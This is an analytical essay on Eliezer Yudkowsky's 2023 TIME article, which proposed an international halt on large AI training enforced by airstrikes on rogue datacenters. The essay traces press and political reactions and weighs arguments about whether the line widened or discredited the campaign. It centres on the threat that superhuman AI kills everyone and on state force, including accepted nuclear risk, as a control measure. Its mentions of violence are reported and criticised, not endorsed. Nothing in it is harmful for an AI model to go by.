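# Talk of airstrikes and its effect on the campaign to pause or halt AI

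## What the 2023 TIME article said about airstrikes

On March 29, 2023, TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that building AI much smarter than people would most likely kill everyone, and that governments should therefore agree to stop training the largest AI systems everywhere, indefinitely. If a country outside the agreement went ahead anyway, he wrote, the participating governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

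The article's line about airstrikes has been associated with the campaign to slow or stop AI ever since. Some people who want a stop think the line helped, because it showed how large the demand really was and made smaller demands look modest. Others think it gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the whole campaign. The campaign has never had a single goal. Some of its members want a pause, which is a temporary stop to training more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Yudkowsky wanted a halt, which is an indefinite, worldwide stop.

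### The letter he was answering

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, two weeks before the article appeared. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general.

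The letter is dated March 22 but was published about a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on March 29, the day Yudkowsky described the letter as "published today". Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported more than 30,000 on March 31, though the institute's own copy of May 5 gives 27,565. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk.

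The letter's one sentence on enforcement says that governments should step in and impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly. It does not say what a government should do about a lab or country that refuses. The letter does ask for "oversight and tracking" of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, so the moderate proposal already included the idea of monitoring hardware.

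Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause, although MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected the signers, but that they were asking for too little. He argued that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He also thought researchers would get only one try, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If both premises are right, a six-month pause would only delay the disaster by six months.

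### The enforcement passage

The plan takes up two paragraphs near the end of a roughly 2,000-word article. The ban on new large training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) would have to be "indefinite and worldwide", and it would bind governments and militaries as well as companies. Yudkowsky tied this scope to diplomacy with China, which would need to see that the United States was not using the ban to get ahead. He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

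Yudkowsky also wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train large models. States would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system and lower the cap over the years. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a fixed cap would allow steadily stronger systems. States would also track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. Up to this point, the plan is a very strict form of arms control.

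The pause letter has no counterpart to the sentence that ends with the airstrike line. In that sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the agreement.

The line's context is easy to miss when it is quoted alone. Yudkowsky was describing a world in which a group of powerful states had already agreed on a halt. Any strike would be by states on a computing site. In the passage, he does not invite private people to attack anything or ask for strikes on the data centers of 2023, when no agreement existed.

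But the sentence is also harsher than it first looks. It describes a country that has not joined the agreement and is still building its cluster, so the strike could come before any forbidden training has begun. Yudkowsky named no step between the intelligence report and the strike, such as an inspection, an ultimatum or sanctions, and he did not say how big a cluster would have to be to justify one.

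The next paragraph has a separate sentence about nuclear war, which alarmed readers at least as much as the airstrike line. Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. He ranked the two this way because he thought superhuman AI would kill everyone, while a nuclear war might leave survivors. The risk came from how a nuclear-armed country might respond after someone destroyed its data center. He did not call in either half of the sentence for launching a nuclear weapon, but a hurried reader can confuse it with the airstrike line a few lines above. Vice ran its story under a headline claiming that he thought nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI.

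Yudkowsky later recalled that the magazine had given him one day to write the article, because otherwise it would not have been topical. He said this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He did not offer the deadline as an excuse, and wrote that he had thought he was putting the airstrike part "quite carefully". The deadline could well explain the missing steps between report and strike. It explains less well why he mentioned force, which he has defended ever since on the ground that a treaty's backers should be honest about what enforcing it may involve.

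### The notes on Twitter

Yudkowsky posted clarifications on Twitter almost at once. People who reposted the article on discussion forums added them at the end, dated March 30 and March 31. Anyone who read only the magazine's version would not have seen them.

In the March 30 note, Yudkowsky answered people who had described the article as a call for violence. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. To distinguish lawful from unlawful force, he wrote that he thinks local rules against building housing are wrong, but that it would still be harmful to shoot the city councilor who enforces them. He made the distinction more precise in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he wrote that lawful force comes from a short list of known sources, under rules that people can learn, so anyone can foresee it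 and avoid it by complying. He also conceded in the March 30 note that a critic could fairly argue that the treaty was not worth the force it might require, and said he had been frank about that force partly so that honest critics could make that argument.

In the March 31 note, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. The strike on the data center would be conventional. But he also wrote that states should carry it out even if the country that had not signed had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He imagined Britain, the United States and China coming to believe that a large training run could kill everyone, while Russia built a cluster and promised nuclear retaliation if anyone attacked it. He argued that the allies would have to tell Russia well in advance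 that they would strike regardless, because Russia might blunder into war if it expected them to back down.

Yudkowsky granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he called a threat against a non-signatory "extraordinary". As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The raid is a precedent for one state bombing another's unfinished facility, but hardly for an alliance enforcing a treaty, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan, which he described as the last resort left after twenty years of trying to find something better.

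The notes show that readers who thought Yudkowsky wanted a nuclear first strike had misread him. They also confirm that he wanted allied states to bomb a site in a nuclear-armed country that had never signed any agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. Misquotation can therefore explain only some of the hostility.

### The White House briefing

The day after the article came out, a reporter raised its argument at a White House press briefing. People often recall the exchange as the moment when Washington laughed at Yudkowsky. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* and Asher's (2023) *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...* both identify the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News. They wrongly put the briefing on a Friday. The official White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*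 (2023), is dated Thursday, March 30.

Doocy began with the pause letter. He told Jean-Pierre that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She replied that the administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", whom he did not name, as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

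The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. Jean-Pierre again referred to the comprehensive process, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic" and asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

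Nobody in the exchange mentioned airstrikes, data centers or nuclear war. The laughter was at the prediction of extinction, which Yudkowsky could have published without a line about enforcement. The briefing is therefore poor evidence that the airstrike line discredited anyone. It is some evidence that the extinction claim alone sounded absurd in that room in March 2023, though the laughter may have been partly due to Doocy's delivery, since he asked about the letter seriously but played the quotation for a laugh. Yudkowsky's admirers can fairly point out that his prediction reached the White House podium within about a day, but that isn't evidence about the effect of the airstrike line either.

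### What "widened" and "discredited" would mean

People who argue about the line draw on two ideas from political science. One is the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can back at a given time without being seen as extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the 1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, and his colleagues named it after him when he died in 2003. Overton wanted to explain what a think tank is for. He thought that politicians mostly find out where the window is and stay inside it, and that it moves when the public changes its mind, which a think tank can help bring about by patient argument. Many people now associate his name with the tactic of saying something far outside the window so that milder proposals look moderate, but that was a later addition.

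That tactic is closer to what sociologists call the radical flank effect, the effect that a movement's radicals have on support for its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines popularized the term in the 1980s with his work on the American civil rights movement. The effect is positive when the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or frighten the authorities into negotiating with them, and negative when the public or the authorities don't distinguish between the two groups and the moderates lose support over what the radicals said or did.

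The moderate letter and the radical reply of March 2023 make an unusually clean pair because both appeared in public on the same day. Asher's report on the briefing contains a small example of the two being lumped together. Just after mentioning MIRI, which had published no letter, he wrote that the White House was responding to "the letter from the institute." The case fits the research on radical flanks less closely in one respect, because those studies often concern radical tactics, such as riots or blocked roads, whereas Yudkowsky only wrote what he thought states should do.

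These terms make the rival claims testable. The airstrike line *widened* the debate if it lets politicians back a pause, a halt or an enforced treaty with less damage to their reputations. In that case, people who read the line before reading a proposal for a pause should find the pause more reasonable than people who read only the proposal. Officials and security analysts should also have become more willing to discuss enforcement, and some of them should attribute that to the article.

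The line *discredited* the campaign if, because of it, people who want a pause or a halt have less support or less access than they would have had. If so, the same experiment should show the opposite result, with less support for a pause among people who have read the line. Officials should also cite the line as a reason for keeping their distance, and moderate groups should be spending time disowning it.

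Each claim depends on what would have happened if Yudkowsky had published the same article without those nine words. A rise in interest in limiting AI after the article is therefore not good evidence of the line's effect. ChatGPT was four months old in March 2023 and GPT-4 was two weeks old, so interest was likely to grow anyway. Mockery of the extinction claim does not count against the airstrike line either, for the reason the briefing illustrates. Both claims could be true, since the line could have made a halt easier for defense analysts to discuss and, in the same months, made senators less willing to meet Yudkowsky's allies. It could also have had almost no effect on the large majority of voters, who never read it.

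## The case for naming military force openly

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky argues that a treaty against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) would need force behind it, and that its backers do harm if they hide this. He does not defend the airstrike line as good publicity, but other people have defended it for its effect on opinion. Some argue that officials trust advocates whose demands match the scale of the danger they describe, and some that an extreme demand makes milder ones easier to voice. One can accept any of these arguments without accepting the others.

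### Why a treaty's backers would mention enforcement

Readers asked Yudkowsky why he would mention an airstrike at all. Part of his answer is that governments sign some treaties and never enforce them, and that a halt would be useless without enforcement. He gives no example, but the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 is one. Dozens of states, including Germany and Japan, renounced war but created no means of stopping a signatory from starting one.

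He thinks a halt cannot work if only some countries take part. Closing one coal-fired power plant reduces carbon dioxide emissions, so even a partial success is worth having. But if Iceland alone allowed people to train ever more capable AI, he argues, a superintelligence built there would kill people everywhere. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the victims, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. The proposal therefore depends on what other states would do about Iceland. Without that part, the article would have described a different treaty, which he believes would be worthless.

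The case depends heavily on how much a delay is worth. One reader commented on the essay that if Google's AI lab closed, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on safety. Someone who believes this can support a pause even if a few countries ignore it, and so has much less reason to talk about bombing.

Yudkowsky also writes that if his treaty proposal had been silent on enforcement, critics would have waved their hands and mocked him for not realizing that somebody might have to enforce it. That expectation was reasonable. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 post by his colleague Nate Soares, quotes Vice President J.D. Vance on whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Anyone who proposes a pause will soon be asked about countries that might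 not go along, and needs an answer. An airstrike would be a poor answer for China, since Yudkowsky's plan has China among the enforcers, but it is at least an answer for a smaller country that refuses to join.

Yudkowsky avoided looking naive by naming military force openly, but critics still misquoted him and called him violent. He complains in the same essay that some accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and oppose most limits on it, have quoted him as calling for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers, which he never wrote in TIME.

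Yudkowsky had also been less careful before. Another reader pointed out beneath the essay that he had imagined, on the *Bankless* podcast, a treaty under which the United States and China would "both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a cluster. MIRI transcribed the interview two weeks before the TIME article, and he later withdrew the remark. So the talk of nuking did not come only from malice, and the episode is a decent argument for working out in advance, in writing, what to say about force.

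### Warning states in advance

The essay's longest argument for naming military force openly is about deterrence. Yudkowsky wants states to threaten force so that nobody has to use it. For the threat to work, the great powers in the treaty would have to convince each other, and every country outside it, that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using their militaries.

His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he thinks diplomats should tell it that this terrified the United States and China, and that they would destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. As in his 2023 note about Russia, he would accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, though he doubts that North Korea would retaliate, because that "wouldn't end well for them". Unlike the 2023 article,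 this version includes diplomacy and an ultimatum between the discovery and the strike.

Yudkowsky argues that many wars have started because one side failed to foresee what would make the other fight. He cites one view of 1939, in which Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself instead of having professional diplomats explain them, and mistook Britain's courtesy for softness. Yudkowsky thinks Saddam Hussein probably made a similar mistake about the United States before invading Kuwait in 1990.

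The Polish example is weaker than it looks, because Hitler was told that Britain would fight and did not believe it. A commenter objected that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, whom he considered an expert on Britain, and that Ribbentrop convinced him the British were bluffing. The German embassy in London reinforced this view by sending translations from newspapers that favored appeasement. The British had also been fairly clear. They publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and in August Neville Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that Britain would fight, mentioning the complaint that plainer British words might have prevented the war of 1914.

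Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is a better example. About a week before it, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, and nobody had warned him plainly that the United States would go to war over Kuwait. Historians still disagree about how much that meeting mattered. Together, the two cases suggest that a threat has to be both clear and believable, and that plain language helps only with clarity. When the target is a nuclear-armed state, making the threat believable is probably harder than making it clear.

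### The argument from candor

In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that people who hear about the danger of such an AI and sensibly say "maybe we should not" build it deserve an honest account of what stopping would take. The appeal is partly moral and partly a claim about persuasion, that listeners compare the size of the demand with the size of the alleged danger and suspect the speaker of hiding something if the two don't match.

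One supporter of Yudkowsky's article wrote that many people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, saw the 2023 pause letter as an attempt by companies losing the AI race to hold back the leader. The supporter thought the article was harder to read that way, since an indefinite worldwide ban that included militaries would not let lagging companies catch up.

MIRI's post on courage makes this argument using the example of SB 1047, a California bill that, as Soares describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit that AI could cause human extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks the bill was hurt by asking for so little, because people who really believed that everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He cites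 Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both men were discussing AI as an ordinary industry, and either had not heard the warning about extinction or were not persuaded by it.

A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if watered down a little more. Soares concedes that the outcome fits both readings.

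His other evidence comes from meetings and from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published in 2025. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest thing anyone said was that future systems might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

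Soares and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials they approached declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote the post, none of the members of Congress among them was willing to endorse the book publicly.

This is some evidence, but Soares admits that it is filtered, and he cannot share the details of most of his conversations with officials. Seven people is a small number, and he doesn't explain how he and Yudkowsky chose them. The friend who worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate, but added that even if blunt talk works in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023, the year of the TIME article.

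Soares's evidence gives some support for telling officials bluntly that AI could kill everyone, but none of it is about force. The post never mentions airstrikes or how states would enforce a treaty, and a retired general can praise a book about extinction without agreeing to every policy in it.

### How an extreme demand might widen the debate

According to the window-widening argument, people who hear an extreme proposal will see a moderate one as milder than they otherwise would, so officials can back the moderate one in public with less damage to their reputations. One commenter on the TIME article made a tactical version of this argument in 2023, saying that nobody dramatically widens the window in under five years by arguing incrementally inside it, so people who share Yudkowsky's view should refuse to moderate their demand.

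The White House briefing touched only on extinction, but there is good evidence that the airstrike proposal reached people who work on policy, often in garbled form. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, wrote in *tlevin's shortform* in 2024 that he regularly heard "bombing datacenters" mentioned as an example of a clearly extreme idea.

Levin also gives the best first-hand account of whether the contrast helps, and it is mixed. He wrote that sometimes it sounded as if mentioning airstrikes had "maybe" made a less radical idea seem more reasonable, as the argument predicts. At other times people used it to argue that "doomers" want crazy things and that nobody should listen to them. Often they took it as a sign that such people are socially clumsy or don't understand politics. These are one person's impressions, not counts, and he was already skeptical of the tactic. Experiments on other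 movements test the contrast more directly.

The evidence for the last step is weaker. Akash, a commenter who disagreed with Levin, had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside AI safety circles what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that people brought ideas that were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand that their idea was moving slowly because it needed one committee's approval and another person's money. Akash thought the TIME article had done good, as had the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about AI. His survey suggests that a radical idea doesn't necessarily end a conversation. But it is weak evidence about what an official would risk saying in public, and he does not report asking anyone about airstrikes.

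The members of Congress who liked the book in private have stayed silent in public, which is more direct evidence on this step. If agreeing with Yudkowsky publicly had become much easier since 2023, one of them might have done it. But the book asks for a halt, and a pause could have become easier to endorse even if a halt did not.

It is also unclear whether moderate proposals are the ones that pass. tlevin thinks the most effective people in Washington look for small wins, each of which leaves less to ask for later. A commenter with long experience there replied that Congress now passes few bills, and that most of those are sweeping laws or huge packages into which members slip many small measures. If the commenter is right, an advocate may gain more from getting the large demand heard than from making a small one look moderate.

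The closest thing to an observed effect on policy is Yudkowsky's own account in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He recalls that the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thinks it plausible that his words had something to do with it. If he is right, the TIME article had not made him someone politicians had to avoid. But they took from him the point that a ban has to reach beyond the border, and they chose export controls to do it.

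The article may have widened the debate further, but it cannot have caused the change that one of its supporters had already noticed when it came out. That supporter, posting extracts from it at the time, wrote that the range of things one could talk about had changed noticeably "in the past few weeks". Another commenter traced the change to ChatGPT and especially to GPT-4.

The window argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from candor. If bluntness earns trust, it does so because listeners think the speaker means it. Listeners who suspect that an advocate is naming a strike to make a pause look mild have reason to discount both proposals. Yudkowsky is fairly safe from that suspicion because he has defended the same demand for three years, but supporters who praise the line as a tactic make it harder to take at face value.

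### Whether a magazine article can deter anyone

A private writer cannot commit a state to anything. North Korea would learn little about American intentions from an opinion piece, and in March 2023 there was no treaty to break. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his essay, since he leaves it to the great powers that have signed such a treaty to warn other countries.

His defenders can reply that the policy the article described included publicly warning what governments would bomb, so the article could hardly avoid mentioning bombing. If voters first hear of possible strikes on the day of the ultimatum, the government will look as if it is bluffing. That can lead to war, as it did in 1939, when Hitler invaded Poland believing that Britain would not fight. Somebody has to raise the subject earlier, and elected officials have little incentive to go first.

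Those are fair replies, but they would also justify mentioning airstrikes in a draft treaty or a defense journal. They don't explain why a general magazine article should introduce airstrikes alongside the idea that AI might kill everyone, which is new to many of its readers. Yudkowsky has to rely on his other reasons for that: the treaty would be worthless without enforcement, and critics would attack the omission.

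### Candor without a weapon

Critics can also object that courage, as Soares himself describes it, doesn't require advocates to mention military force. In a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he defines it as naming the real problem plainly, and says it is compatible with politely telling a senator that he need not agree. In the discussion below the post, he gives examples of statements that meet this standard, such as "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" and the view that humanity shouldn't be racing toward superintelligence at all. An advocate whose real worry is superintelligence would fail it by saying that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. tlevin similarly distinguishes the public warnings from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which he welcomed, from proposals that particular actors take particular radical steps.

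Yudkowsky's essay opens with the humorist P.J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxation ultimately depends on a gun, and he says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that his treaty does not invoke force. Taken alone, this reasoning would oblige anyone proposing a law to mention the force behind it. Yet nobody calls a senator evasive for proposing a tax without mentioning prison, because everyone knows that people who refuse to pay can go there.

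A better reply is that readers of the TIME article had no such background knowledge. Someone who reads about an "international agreement" to halt AI would not guess that it includes attacks on a country that never joined. If an advocate thinks the agreement should include such attacks but doesn't say so, readers may approve of something much milder than the advocate wants.

Yudkowsky could still have described the danger and the halt first, and explained the strikes only when somebody asked about countries that refuse, as a reporter or a senator surely would have. He could also have written that the allies should enforce the treaty "by force if necessary". But people would have filled in the details of that vaguer phrase themselves, and some would have assumed he meant nuclear weapons, as some did even though he wrote "airstrike".

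## The case that the airstrike line discredited halt advocates

The case against the airstrike line has four steps. An airstrike is easy to picture and fits in a headline, so journalists lead with it and many readers never reach the reasons for thinking AI dangerous. Opponents then use the phrase to label everyone who wants limits on AI. People with milder views suffer for being associated with Yudkowsky. Anyone who later proposes a halt must first explain whether they support bombing. One of Yudkowsky's readers anticipated the first step in a forum discussion of the article. Writing that "simpler messages move faster than more nuanced messages," the reader worried that people would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers" when Yudkowsky had asked for a coalition to enforce a treaty.

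The first two steps did happen, at least in places. The last two are harder to document.

### How the press covered the line

Vice came closest to what the critics describe. It reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", and that his plan would inevitably cause a wider war, neither of which he had written. A few paragraphs later it quoted the enforcement passage, so a careful reader could see that he had written of running "some risk of nuclear exchange", not of threatening one. It also assumed that the United States and China would bomb each other, and imagined a Chinese strike on a data center in San Antonio, although Yudkowsky wanted both countries in the agreement. Most of the piece is about nuclear war. His reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone get a few sentences, and the writer dismisses them by calling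 the AI systems of 2023 "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together without understanding them.

Futurism treated the same article differently. It added dramatic phrases of its own ("by any means necessary", "hell to pay" for violators) and put "bomb datacenters" in the page's web address. But it quoted the airstrike line correctly, left out the sentence about nuclear exchange, and gave more room to the danger of AI than to airstrikes. It reported Yudkowsky's view that people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, but only with precision, preparation and new science. It also cited a survey in which a number of experts were deeply concerned. The piece poked fun at him for bringing up his daughter, then concluded that his take "may be worth a listen".

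The trade press also picked up the line. Data Center Dynamics, which covers the data center industry, used it as a headline and quoted the surrounding passage accurately. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* begins, "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don’t Wear Fedoras* (2023) has the subtitle "Should we bomb the GPU clusters? A primer." The article is an 18-minute introduction to the subject, so in that case the bombing was used to attract readers to the argument and did not replace it.

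A handful of articles can't show how the press as a whole behaved, especially since people remember the ones that led with bombs. They do show that the line made headlines and crowded out the argument in some articles but not others. The worst headline, in Vice, came from the separate sentence on nuclear exchange, which would have remained if an editor had cut only the nine words about a rogue datacenter. That sentence probably caused some of the damage that people blame on the airstrike line.

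### Alarm among people who shared the worry

Some of the harshest criticism came from the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that studies how to do the most good and takes AI risk unusually seriously. One commenter, who was "genuinely frightened" of AI as capable as people, called bombing data centers in nuclear-armed countries insane and thought it more likely than AI to kill everyone. Another expected the campaign to "lose credibility" and have more trouble working with people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A third predicted that the plan would "get everyone else labelled luddites and fearmongerers", especially if decades passed without a catastrophe.

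Others defended the passage as describing an ordinary treaty "with teeth". A critic replied that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries "whether or not they sign", which is not how treaties normally work. The critic added that the phrase "with teeth" hid that he was proposing war.

All of these commenters were guessing how other people would react. A post by someone who works in global health is closer to evidence, because it describes the writer's own reaction. On reading the passage, the writer first wondered whether it was "representative of AI safety folks". They had heard of people outside the field comparing the article to something from a terrorist organization, which they considered too strong, and they couldn't see what the sentences on nuclear escalation added. This is a small example of the third step of the chain, since a sympathetic outsider read one man's article and began to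 wonder about other people in AI safety.

As an informal test, one forum member sent the article to four friends who had no connection with effective altruism and did not work on AI. One friend had trouble seeing why AI would want to kill everyone but favored slowing development drastically because experts took the risk seriously. Another thought safeguards made sense but found the article overwrought, with links missing from the argument. The member came away thinking that people outside the movement were open to the article's ideas. But four friends are a small sample, and they had read the whole article, whereas critics worry about readers who see only the headline.

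Wil Perkins objected to showing the article to outsiders. In a longer comment he predicted that such messaging would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or people working on AI, and that these would "discredit AI safety and potentially EA [effective altruism] entirely". He also wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes". A commenter who corrected him then said that the military response might plausibly include nuclear weapons, and withdrew the remark only after learning of Yudkowsky's clarification. One critic and one defender, on a forum where people follow this subject closely, thus misread Yudkowsky in the same direction, which counts against the view that only hostile readers did.

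### What accelerationists and investors did with it

Mike Solana, editor of the technology and politics newsletter Pirate Wires, gave the line its most hostile early treatment in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* in April 2023. He summarized the plan loosely, saying Yudkowsky wanted to "airstrike any country" that builds new GPU clusters, which turns an attack on a building into an attack on a country and leaves out the agreement. But he then quoted the nuclear sentence and the airstrike line word for word, and said he would not politely pretend that Yudkowsky hadn't written them.

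He then extended the argument to private violence. He wrote that he had never believed people who call abortion murder unless they were planting pipe bombs at clinics, and that most AI doomers evidently don't believe what they say either. He doubted that Yudkowsky would arm himself but worried about unstable readers looking for a reason to act violently, and ended, "You're going to get someone killed." He and Perkins both wrote three years before someone attacked Sam Altman's house, but a correct prediction of violence doesn't show that the airstrike line caused it.

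Solana also complained that the "calls for real-world violence" had "largely, incredibly, received a pass" from the thoughtful people in tech, including most industry leaders. This counts against the critics' case, because he had every reason to report a backlash and couldn't see one. However, he was writing only days after the article came out.

The most consequential use came in June, when Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) wrote that people who believe in killer AI want restrictions ranging from a ban on development up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and linked to the TIME article. The mention of airstrikes is a fair paraphrase, though it omits the international agreement they would enforce. The mention of nuclear war is false, because Yudkowsky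 had treated it as a risk to accept, not a restriction to impose.

Andreessen divided the people who want AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. He wrote that because the Baptists' position was so extreme and was "already calling for physical violence", he would do something he normally wouldn't and question their motives as well. He then compared them to California's cults, some of which have ended in killing. He thus used the airstrike line as an excuse to discuss what sort of people the Baptists were, as critics of the line had feared.

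But the excuse fills only a few sentences of Andreessen's essay, which Guzman (2023) described as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen also rejected fears about jobs, inequality and harm to society, which have nothing to do with airstrikes. He seems unlikely to have supported a pause even if Yudkowsky had been more tactful.

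Later critics of halt advocates had other complaints. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and accelerationists blamed effective altruists. Fortune (2023) quoted a poster named Parlmer, who told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that everybody was now ready to throw them out of "polite sane person company". If he meant "now" literally, they had still been in polite company eight months after the TIME article. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" over money. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he alleged a billion-dollar plot to turn the public against AI.

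The label "doomer" predates the airstrike line. Futurism's piece on the TIME article mentioned that a Bloomberg journalist had already called Yudkowsky a doomer after he argued with Altman on Twitter. The airstrike line gave opponents something vivid to attach to a label they already had.

The airstrike line hasn't disappeared. Andreessen's firm, a16z, still features his essay on its AI page, and in 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast about the essay. But the episode summary discusses open markets and misplaced fears of catastrophe, and doesn't mention airstrikes. In 2024, as the previous section described, Trevor Levin was still regularly hearing "bombing datacenters" from people in policy. The phrase seems to have lasted better as a stock example of a crazy idea than as part of prominent attacks.

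### "Bombing", "nuking" and what he wrote

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers people who quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters" and then protest that he pretty much said so: "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important." He means that opponents change his wording because the true wording would hurt him less. He thinks it is clear even out of context that he meant force used by states to protect a ban that was already working.

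The shortened phrase does leave out important details about the states, the agreement and the breach. Without them, a reader can imagine what he calls "some guy with a truck bomb", which makes it much easier for an opponent to accuse him of inciting crime.

Still, people can shorten a quotation without malice, and an airstrike is a bombing in ordinary English. The verb "bomb" appeared in AI Magazine and Every, neither of which had any obvious reason to smear Yudkowsky, and in forum comments by people who share his fear. He was also ridiculed by people who quoted him accurately. Solana reproduced both sentences exactly, put "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals, and told him he sounded like "a raving lunatic".

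The reply is much weaker on "nuking datacenters". Yudkowsky is entitled to complain about the misquotation. In the essay he says there is "absolutely no reason to nuke a noncompliant datacenter". But he did accept some risk of nuclear war in the TIME article, and in his North Korean example three years later he is more careful about diplomacy but no less willing to accept that risk.

A critic could therefore accurately write that Yudkowsky would bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country and accept the chance of a nuclear attack in return. The misquotation gets the weapon wrong and has the allies use nuclear weapons first, which matters a lot for judging him fairly, but few voters would find the accurate version much more reassuring.

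### Reviews of the 2025 book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* returned to the subject of airstrikes, and two of them contradicted each other about what the book says. One said that Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to be ready to bomb unregistered data centers even at the risk of nuclear war, and quoted the book's reason, that "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The other thought the publishers were trying to make Yudkowsky look sane to people who buy books in airports, and noted "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time".

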